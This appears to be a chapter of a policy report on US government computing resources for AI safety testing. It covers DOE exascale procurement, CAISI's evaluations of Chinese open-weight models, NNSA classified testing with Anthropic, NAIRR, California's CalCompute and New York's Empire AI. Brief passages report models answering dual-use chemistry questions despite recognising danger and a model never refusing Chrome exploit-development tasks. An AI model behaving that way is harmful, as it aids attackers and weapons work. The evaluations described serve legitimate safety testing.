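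The government also paid for research years before it placed an order. From 2012 the Energy Department ran a series of programmes to develop parts for exascale computers, funded by its science office and the NNSA. Most of the sums below come from the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, and the last is from the Department of Energy (2017).

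| Programme | Year of award | Federal money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | $62.5 million | Processors, memory and storage |
| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | $25.4 million | Networks that connect the processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | Memory and complete computing nodes |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | Turning the designs into products |

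The total is about $455 million. Companies had to pay at least 40% of the cost of their projects, and in return they kept the intellectual property. One official described the aim as technology that is "first of a kind but not one of a kind". The laboratories wrote short programs that imitated the most demanding parts of their real codes, to show engineers what the machines would have to do without handing over codes that were secret or unwieldy.

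The programmes set a goal of 20 megawatts for each exaflop (a million teraflops) of computing power. Frontier, the first exascale machine, needed 14.5 megawatts per exaflop when it opened in 2022. Its processors and network came partly from this research. That account comes from the project that funded the research, and some of the progress would have happened anyway. A director at Nvidia, for example, said PathForward led the company to start earlier on technologies it was already considering. Even so, the government changed what chip makers worked on and when.

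Orders and research reinforced each other in the development of El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, which combines a general processor and an AI-style accelerator in one package. The American chip company AMD had developed this design idea in the government programmes. Oak Ridge, the laboratory that houses Frontier, had ordered from the same supplier as Livermore but wanted its machine a year sooner. Livermore argued that it should get a better chip in return for the later delivery, and AMD brought the MI300A forward. According to Sandia National Laboratories, AMD then released new versions of its software almost weekly for long stretches, while staff at the weapons laboratories tested them on their own programs.

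### Buying power after the AI boom

The sums that gave the laboratories this influence are now small beside what AI companies spend. El Capitan's purchase price would cover about 15 days of Anthropic's maximum rent to xAI for Colossus and part of a second data centre. The $258 million that six companies shared over three years under PathForward is less than 4% of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus alone. GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes the agency's head, Brandon Williams, as calling the government's spending on AI "a rounding error" beside industry's. Williams said that the government could no longer set the pace or the terms. He was speaking at an Amazon cloud event and arguing for buying more from cloud companies, but the figures support his point about scale.

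The laboratories also have fewer companies to choose from. After losing the El Capitan contract, IBM stepped back from building the largest scientific machines, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray. McCoy and colleagues count only HPE and Intel as remaining bidders. *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies study of the NNSA's computing needs, noted that a single company was assembling every American exascale system. It concluded that cloud providers had much more influence than the NNSA on the market, for technology and skilled staff alike. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that HPE will also build its next two machines, this time with Nvidia chips.

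Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of the newest chips for their own data centres and do not sell them, so a weapons laboratory that wanted to use them would have to rent. Weapons codes need very precise arithmetic, while AI work can use less precise numbers, and chip makers have a growing incentive to design for AI. The National Academies were unsure whether the resulting chips would suit weapons codes.

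The government still has some influence in this niche. AMD's weekly software updates date from 2023, well into the AI boom, and AMD has more reason than Nvidia to please a demanding customer because it is trying to catch up. Livermore has also written much of its own system software, so it can consider suppliers that offer good hardware without a complete product. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a government computing centre for Microsoft, thinks the state has no chance of catching up with industry in AI, but still has a role in high-precision scientific computing and a special interest in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure.

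For AI safety, this kind of influence would be useful mainly in hardware design. A government could pay chip makers to develop a safety feature, such as a tamper-proof record of how a chip is used, much as it paid for energy efficiency. Energy efficiency saves every buyer money, but the largest buyers might not want a record of what they do, and a customer as small as the NNSA would struggle to make the feature standard unless a law required it. Even in 1999, when the laboratories had the three fastest machines, their orders influenced how companies built computers but gave the government no say in how other customers used them.

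### Why AI testing is a different kind of problem

If private companies had owned the nuclear weapons and the test records, the US government could not have used El Capitan to certify warheads without the companies' cooperation. Governments are in roughly that position with closed AI models, because the developers hold the weights and the internal records.

The laboratories need so much computing power because the United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them and must simulate the explosions instead, whereas an AI evaluator can run the model and observe what it does. Ordinary AI testing has no equivalent of the step from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulation, which multiplied the work a thousandfold, although long agent tests and training experiments can use a great deal of computing power.

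Nuclear scientists could also check their results against records of more than 1,000 explosions of weapons of known design. AI evaluators can confirm that a model broke into a simulated network, but they have no comparable record of AI systems causing catastrophes. This makes it much harder to know whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. Evaluators could run more tests on a larger computer, but that would not give them such a record.

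Nuclear weapons also change slowly enough for a long programme to be useful. ASCI could aim for a machine ten years away, and three-dimensional simulation could take 25 years to become routine, because the stockpile would still be there. Williams says procurement cycles of five to seven years are now too long for the government. AI developers release several models in that time, so a machine designed for the problems of one generation may arrive after the urgent questions have changed.

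The government can also act on what it learns about its own weapons. If a simulation suggests that an old part has become unreliable, the government can replace the part or withdraw the weapon. The developer of a closed AI model decides whether to change or withdraw it, unless a law provides otherwise.

The comparison is stronger for open-weight models, because a government can keep its own copy. It is strongest for the risk that an AI model might help someone build a nuclear weapon. An evaluator needs to know the correct answers to judge whether a model's answers would help, and many of the correct answers are secrets held by the weapons laboratories, which now also test AI models.

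## US model testing at CAISI and the Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy owns Frontier and El Capitan, two of the world's most powerful scientific supercomputers, but the government's civilian AI testers run models on cloud servers. The testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published most of its evaluations as CAISI.

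### A $15 million institute

CAISI has about $15 million a year, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants its funding increased. Congress provided $10 million for 2026, and the rest comes from a loan spread over two years. Britain's AISI has nearly six times as much. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so CAISI's whole budget would cover only about 43 of them. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House requested $27 million for 2027 and that its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress CAISI would benefit from more resources.

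IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. About $5.7 million of that is for compute, which IFP sets at 8% of spending on staff and overheads. At Amazon's price for reserved H100s, this would buy 950,000 GPU-hours, 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. If CAISI's present budget were split the same way, the compute share would buy about 170,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 chips for ten weeks. IFP consulted leading evaluation organisations for its estimates, so evaluators apparently expect to spend far more on staff than on chips. The 8% could be too low if tests of AI agents keep getting longer.

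CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements. In the first ones, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers. More American companies agreed to pre-release testing in 2026, but the government has not disclosed the terms.

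CAISI also works with companies that write tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions cover procedures with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has kept them private so that developers cannot train models on them. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own. The argument is sound, although Scale sells tests and would benefit if governments accepted it. Scale is also not neutral because Meta, which develops its own models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025.

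CAISI's control over its own results is less secure. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI has published several evaluations since then, all of Chinese models. The last evaluation of an American model in NIST's list of CAISI publications seems to be the December 2024 joint test with Britain. If the reports were right, the order may have covered only American developers.

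### Chinese models on cloud servers

CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from a public website and running them on what it calls its "own cloud-based servers". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists three types of Nvidia chip but does not name the cloud provider. "Own" probably means that CAISI controlled the servers, not that the government had bought them. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet, as AISI does.

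| Open-weight model | Evaluation published | Main finding | Where CAISI ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Cloud-based H200 and B200 chips |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier | Cloud-based H200, B200 and B300 chips |

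CAISI kept its private test questions from the Chinese developers by avoiding their own online services. A state-owned machine would not have protected the questions any better. CAISI also repeated some of the developers' published tests to check that it had set the models up properly, and it got similar scores.

The lag in the table comes from a method that psychologists developed for school exams. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

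pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the observed results, assuming that a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It then looks for the date when American models reached the ability of the model being tested. For DeepSeek V4, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

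DeepSeek's own results had put the model about two months behind. The difference came partly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, according to CAISI. The government used rented chips and a good set of private questions to learn something that DeepSeek's results did not show.

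CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and the model never refused.

CAISI has not done the testing that would benefit most from more chips. It warned that anyone hosting GLM-5.2 could remove its safeguards, but it did not test a version without them. It also limited DeepSeek V4 to a million tokens on each of the hardest tasks. AISI has found that the best models can do much longer cyber tasks with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. CAISI weights tokens before counting them, so the budgets are not directly comparable, but DeepSeek V4 may well be capable of more than CAISI's test showed. A larger cloud budget would solve both problems.

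### Tests that need secret knowledge

CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on classified ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November 2024, the government created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce as a forum for such coordination. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists its first members as coming from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them.

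The TRAINS taskforce covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. Through it, CAISI could ask a weapons scientist whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct, which CAISI could not determine with more computing power. The taskforce seems to have published no results, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in classified cyber testing. The order called for classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and asked developers to let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. NIST is only consulted on the disclosure framework and is not among the agencies that design the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order came with no new money.

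The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government under contract and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

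The best-documented classified test of an AI model took place on a company's computers. The NNSA, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in 2024 to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic told *Wired* in 2025 that it had installed a then-leading version of Claude in a Top Secret environment for the NNSA to test. *Wired* reported that Amazon's Top Secret cloud, which the Energy Department was already using, had made this possible.

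The NNSA then had to help Anthropic block dangerous questions without revealing the secrets that made them dangerous. It wrote a list of warning signs that was sensitive but not classified, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in early tests and was already checking real conversations with Claude. Those tests used invented conversations, so they are limited evidence of how well it catches real attempts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued in *Wired* that a model that has never seen nuclear secrets may fail the NNSA's questions because it lacks the knowledge, which would not show that the questions were thorough.

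Secrecy in this case required an accredited system, which a company can own. Before a computer can handle classified data, officials check its building, network, software and staff. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2014, and other large cloud companies now offer similar services. But accreditation does not remove conflicts of interest. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had a stake in the model that the NNSA was testing on Amazon's servers.

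Developers will sometimes agree to put a closed model's weights on a government computer. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories to use in scientific and national security research. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratory could offer a guarded site and thousands of useful chips. Anthropic's deployment in Amazon's cloud suggests that the guarded site mattered more than who owned the chips.

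### New machines under the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is adding AI computers much faster than it used to add scientific ones. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, which can also include secure commercial clouds. The order's priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, but not AI safety. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

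The department announced several of the machines shortly before the mission began, with different arrangements for paying for them.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice and Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia and Oracle | Industry and government, through a partnership |
| Lux and Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with Oracle also involved in Lux | About $1 billion of public and private money for both |
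| Mission | Los Alamos | Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia | The NNSA, for classified weapons work |

In October 2025 an Energy Department official told Reuters that under the Oak Ridge deal, the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. This gets the government new hardware quickly and cheaply, but "publicly owned" is at best a loose description of a machine that a company has paid for and partly uses.

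The announcements left out how many hours the companies would get and who would have priority when the companies and the department wanted the same chips. These terms matter most for Solstice because of its size. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, would make it nearly six times as powerful as El Capitan for AI work. If the companies took half the hours, the public half would still be equivalent to almost three El Capitans. The department might therefore gain a lot of capacity while giving up some control. If it tested OpenAI's models on Solstice, it would also be using a machine built with Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power.

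Mission is closer to the traditional arrangement, in which the state buys a machine for its own secret work. An AI tester could use such a machine only if the weapons programme gave up some of its computing time.

### Promises obtained without chips

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies accepted the first deadlines, which give each until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards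 are to follow in January.

The government offered no computing time in return, and the companies had little reason to want any. Its bargaining power came from its ability to restrict and regulate them. In June it had shown that it was willing to use this power by barring foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering turning the accord into binding rules. Faced with that prospect, a company might well prefer a voluntary agreement that it can help to write.

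The accord covers parts of a company that CAISI's tests cannot. An auditor with good access could check whether staff respond to warnings about a model or whether a monitoring system works, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. But the companies choose their auditors and presumably pay them, and missing a deadline carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. By early December the accord had produced a timetable but no audits. The older voluntary arrangement has the better record so far, because AISI's tests of GPT-5 had already led OpenAI to fix more than a dozen flaws.

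The government will learn little from the audits if the companies keep the findings to themselves. If the findings go to the accord's task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, officials will need people who can judge whether an audit was careful or merely reassuring. CAISI's staff would be well suited to this and would not need more chips to do it.

### Borrowing from another department

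Frontier, at Oak Ridge, could easily hold the models that CAISI tests. Kimi K3 would fit in the fast memory of 11 of Frontier's more than 9,000 nodes. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers because Z.ai seemed to serve it to customers that way, and Frontier's chips were designed before AI developers widely used that format. To use Frontier, CAISI would have had to adapt the model or test a different version. El Capitan's newer chips can handle 8-bit numbers, but it is on a classified network, which makes it awkward for public evaluations by a civilian institute.

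Timing is a bigger obstacle. The Energy Department awards up to 60% of the time on its leading open-science machines through INCITE, a yearly competition in which applicants propose large research projects months before they can start. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July. CAISI cannot wait for the next INCITE round if it has to test a model within three weeks. Laboratory directors can grant smaller amounts of time throughout the year, which would be enough for many tests, but CAISI would still have to request it and prepare its software for an unfamiliar machine. A cloud account is simpler for an institute that may spend only about $1 million a year on compute.

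The Energy Department's machines therefore give CAISI very little testing capacity unless the department reserves time on them for it. The department's scientists are harder to replace than its machines, because cloud companies don't supply nuclear weapons expertise. CAISI can reach those scientists through TRAINS. A similar standing arrangement for computing time would use almost none of the department's capacity, since about 30 of Solstice's 100,000 chips could hold Kimi K3, but it would have to fit the terms the department has agreed with Nvidia and Oracle.

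## Research access in the United States: donated cloud credits and a planned public cluster

Unlike CAISI, many university researchers who study AI safety cannot pay for a cloud account. The main federal programme for them, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), offers time on public machines and credits from companies, some of which develop the models the researchers want to study. California has planned a publicly owned cluster, but its legislature has not funded it.

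### The NAIRR pilot

In 2020, Congress ordered a plan for a national research resource, and a task force delivered it in January 2023. That October, President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, 90 days to start a pilot. The pilot opened in January 2024, as Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

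NAIRR is a website and a selection process through which researchers get access to resources that other organisations own. It has no supercomputer of its own. The public share includes university machines that NSF supports, such as Delta in Illinois and Frontera in Texas. The Energy Department added test machines at Argonne and time on Summit, the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2019, which Oak Ridge retired during the pilot's first year.

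The private share comes from more than 25 companies and non-profit organisations. NSF lists what each promised, and some of the pledges are for a particular kind of research.

| Donor | Contribution | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and access to advanced models | General |
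| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Research and courses at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change |
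| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training a model for scientific research |

Some of the help for safety research is tools and data rather than compute. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered tools for making AI systems robust against attacks, and IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety.

Researchers compete for access by applying through the website, and NAIRR matches the winners to a resource. One project can use several resources. For example, a University of Michigan group looking for better battery materials used Nvidia's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models.

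The pilot had made more than 150 awards by October 2024, and NSF counted over 800 research projects by September 2026. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators, presumably including people who used NAIRR for teaching.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was the main theme of NAIRR's first call for proposals, in early 2024. Early projects included work on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes. Doctoral students in Utah used DeltaAI, a public machine in Illinois, to test whether language models remain accurate and trustworthy after engineers compress them to run on cheaper hardware, a useful safety question that they needed chips to answer. But within months NAIRR was also supporting research on crop pests, permafrost, wildfires and videos for deaf students.

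NSF now puts interpretability, security and trust last among NAIRR's four goals, after scientific discovery, training and wider access. Bruch quotes a leader of the new operations centre saying it is aligned with the Genesis Mission, whose priority fields do not include AI safety. Isambard-AI has moved in a similar direction. Planning for NAIRR began in 2020 with the aim of helping American AI researchers in general, so the emphasis on safety in early 2024 may have been the exception.

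### A $35 million office

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2026 NSF extended it by awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The staff will build a single national website, coordinate the organisations that provide resources, train users, and move the parts of the pilot that worked into a lasting service.

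The award comes to $7 million a year. At Amazon's price for reserved H100s, the whole sum would buy about 1.2 million GPU-hours a year, or 2.5% of what Isambard-AI can supply. But the centre needs the money for people and software, so the computing time will still have to come from public centres and donors. Some of it may come from Horizon, which the Texas centre was due to open in 2026. Bates reports that Horizon will have 100 times the AI computing power of Frontera, NSF's largest system in 2024.

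Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* describes NAIRR as becoming permanent. That description fits the programme better than its funding, which is a five-year award worth a little over 1% of the $2.6 billion that the task force wanted to spend over six years. The CREATE AI Act of 2023 would have established NAIRR in law, but Congress did not pass it that session.

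Free computing time is also of little use to a group that can't pay its staff. Government Executive reports that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, a subject NAIRR had supported a year earlier.

### What a dollar of credit buys

Nvidia's and Microsoft's cloud donations total $44 million. At the 2026 price of Amazon's reserved H100s, that would buy 7.4 million GPU-hours, or about 15% of one year on Isambard-AI. Divided equally among 800 projects, it comes to $55,000 each, or 9,200 GPU-hours. That would run Kimi K3, which needs at least 70 H100s, for five and a half days. The average is close to the 10,000 GPU-hours that any British researcher can request through Isambard-AI's smallest route. Actual awards vary widely, and many projects use public machines instead of cloud credits.

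The dollar value of a credit also makes the gift look bigger than it is. Microsoft's $20 million would buy 1.6 million H100-hours at its on-demand price of $12.29 per hour. A large customer with a one-year contract was paying about $2.35 per hour in March 2026, so Microsoft could have sold those hours for less than $4 million. The donation is still worth having, because a university group could not have got the contract price. But a government that reports donated credits at face value overstates how much compute its researchers receive.

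Public machines and cloud credits also differ in what happens to unused time. If a project on a public machine doesn't use its allocation, the operators can give the hours to somebody else, and the state loses nothing. Cloud credits usually expire, and the company can then sell the unused capacity. A safety researcher may have good reasons to use credits slowly, for instance because the model to be tested is not out yet.

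Cloud companies also charge customers to move data out. At a typical list price of about $0.09 per gigabyte, a researcher would pay around $500 to copy Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes of weights elsewhere, and up to $9,000 for a 100-terabyte dataset. Providers often waive part of these charges for universities. The fees are unlikely to stop a well-funded laboratory from switching providers, but they give a small group that started on one company's credits a reason to stay after the credits run out.

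Federal agencies can avoid depending on donated credits by buying cloud services themselves. CloudBank, which NSF funds, manages commercial cloud accounts for university researchers and is available through NAIRR. The National Institutes of Health's STRIDES programme negotiates discounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and researchers pay the lower price from their grants. An agency can negotiate expiry dates, data charges and confidentiality more easily when it is paying than when it is accepting a donation.

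### Research on a donor's own products

OpenAI's credits for safety research may compromise the independence of the researchers who use them, since many will be studying OpenAI's models. A donor can influence research without suppressing results, by choosing which subjects to support and forbidding some kinds of test in its terms of use. Because the models run on its servers, it may also be able to see the researchers' questions. A group that hopes for more credits next year has a reason to avoid a study that would embarrass the donor.

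This argument rests on incentives and would be very hard to confirm, because the main effect would be that some studies were never proposed. OpenAI's condition also directs its money towards safety research, which might otherwise lose out to drug discovery. Anthropic's donation is for climate research, where the company has much less at stake in the results.

A public supercomputer would solve only part of the problem. The Utah students could use one because they were testing models whose weights they could load onto it, but a researcher who studies a closed model needs its developer's servers, however much compute the state owns. A government can buy that access instead of relying on the developer's donations. AISI has reported a cost of $85 for a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's models, and at that price $1 million in model credits would pay for almost 12,000 long agent runs. For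 studies of closed models, independence depends much more on who pays, who selects the projects and what the terms allow than on who owns the chips.

Britain has tried to weaken the influence of any one donor by pooling money from many. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, and four companies with a direct interest in the subject: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In its first round, the fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It can also provide credits for cloud computing and model access.

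Amazon offered up to £5 million of the cloud credits. At Amazon's price for reserved H100s, that would buy 1.1 million GPU-hours, about as much as a single start-up can get on Isambard-AI. AISI has priority on Isambard-AI but uses a company's cloud to support outside researchers. This makes sense for a fund with grantees in many countries, because a cloud account works anywhere and needs no agreement about who may use a British national machine.

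Pooled funding helps because a researcher who annoys one company still has the other funders. It works best where the companies want the same thing as the public. They generally want to know how to make a model follow instructions, but have less reason to pay for a study of whether their own monitoring works. The fund also depends on its backers staying interested. AISI has closed the fund to applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

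### CalCompute, a cluster without a budget

California plans to build a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute, which is meant to give its researchers an alternative to computing power donated by companies. The plan is in one section of SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of the law regulates developers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates a consortium of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and the technology field to design a cluster for advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, the cluster must support research that benefits the public and give more people access to compute. It must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and train its users, and the University of California should house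 it if possible.

The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. It must survey the computing resources California already has, estimate what CalCompute would cost, suggest how to pay for it, propose rules for choosing users, and describe any planned deals with companies. The law lets the university accept private donations for the cluster, so public ownership alone would not keep AI companies from becoming donors here too.

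This section of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and the 2026 budget did not. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was dropped from the budget during a review in May. An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's blessing. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to publish its report by the deadline. Manifund's *calcompute framework report research funding* is a page on a site for charitable projects where a group asks for donations to write the report that SB 53 calls for. The legislature has no duty to adopt a plan written by volunteers, and the volunteers have no power to allocate chips.

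The rest of SB 53 needed no such appropriation. Large developers must now publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Companies may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

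These duties give California information about what happens inside AI companies that no outside test on a public cluster could reveal. The state has to trust much of what the companies write, and a $1 million penalty is small for firms of this size. Still, the law allows a fairly direct comparison between using legal power and owning computers, since the duties are in force while the cluster is waiting for a budget.

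### Safety leaves the plan and returns

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. CalCompute's primary focus was originally research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models, along with fair access to innovation. SB 53 required only that the research benefit the public, and "safe" was one of four adjectives describing the kind of AI the cluster should advance.

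The plan's supporters now emphasise who can afford to take part in AI development. In *What Is CalCompute?*, California Compute, a coalition of students, academics and campaign groups, argues that three companies control two thirds of the world's cloud market and that a start-up's survival depends on their goodwill. The coalition compares CalCompute to the postal service. Its argument does not depend on AI models being dangerous.

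In a November 2026 report on the state's AI laws, the Government Operations Agency again proposed a safety role for CalCompute. It recommended CalCompute as a publicly owned resource where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and check whether safety measures work. The agency would fund CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess models under another new state law.

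A surcharge on verification would be steadier than donations, and developers could not attach conditions to it. The revenue would depend on how much developers spend on verification. At Isambard-AI's costs, owning 200 chips would cost about $2.9 million a year, so developers would have to spend $29 million a year on verification for a 10% surcharge to cover it. They might well spend that much if the state made verification compulsory, but if it stayed voluntary, a developer could avoid the surcharge by not hiring a verifier.

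According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency's report also recommends compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's development and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, the law would give testers access to closed models, and they could use CalCompute for work that needs public chips. If it funded only CalCompute, researchers could study open-weight models in depth but would have no new access to closed ones.

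The people planning the cluster may not put safety first either. Daniel Romo, who directs the volunteer consortium, told StateScoop that safety oversight was very important but only a small part of what communities need. He wants universities, charities and local groups to have a say in how AI develops. Isambard-AI serves a similarly broad range of purposes, which has left the machine full and given safety work no priority. A legislature that wants CalCompute to test models would therefore be wise to reserve hours for testing in the law.

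California negotiated half-price access to Claude for its state agencies in June 2026. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges in the state are building data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while they continue to use commercial products.

### Empire AI

An American state can build a cluster like this when the money is available, as New York has done. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, a month before a California senator introduced SB 1047. The state committed up to $275 million, and universities and philanthropists brought the total to more than $400 million. The first machine was running at the University at Buffalo by the end of 2024, and a larger one followed.

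The two states differed most in the order they did things. Hochul put Empire AI in the state budget and signed up the universities at the start, while California wrote CalCompute into a contested safety bill and left the funding for later. Empire AI's donors also paid for hardware that the consortium controls, so they have less continuing influence than a company that lends time on its own cloud.

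New York set up Empire AI for university research that serves the public good, in fields from medicine to climate. Safety researchers at the member universities can compete for time on it. But the state did not set it up to test frontier models, and its existence does not oblige developers to provide their models. Empire AI is now taking part in California's volunteer consortium.

### The argument for a public option

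Sitaraman and Pascal make a more ambitious case than either state has. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal, two policy scholars who have both worked in or advised government, call for publicly owned data centres, publicly trained models and a large technical staff in the federal government. They complain that NAIRR is small and not truly public, because it depends on the dominant AI companies for compute. Much of their case concerns competition and national defence. The part about safety goes roughly as follows:

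1. AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the government should take the possibility seriously even though experts disagree about how likely it is.
2. Companies invest too little in safety, because it benefits everyone and earns them little.
3. The government should therefore be at the cutting edge of safety research.
4. To get there, public employees and independent researchers need public infrastructure on which they can build and test frontier models.
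5. If an extremely dangerous model does emerge, publicly accountable officials should be the first to work with it, in a guarded facility.

Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist who moved from a government computing centre to Microsoft, went through the paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure, which a public competitor might threaten, but also has first-hand experience of government computing. The post is angry, and some of its objections are much better than others.

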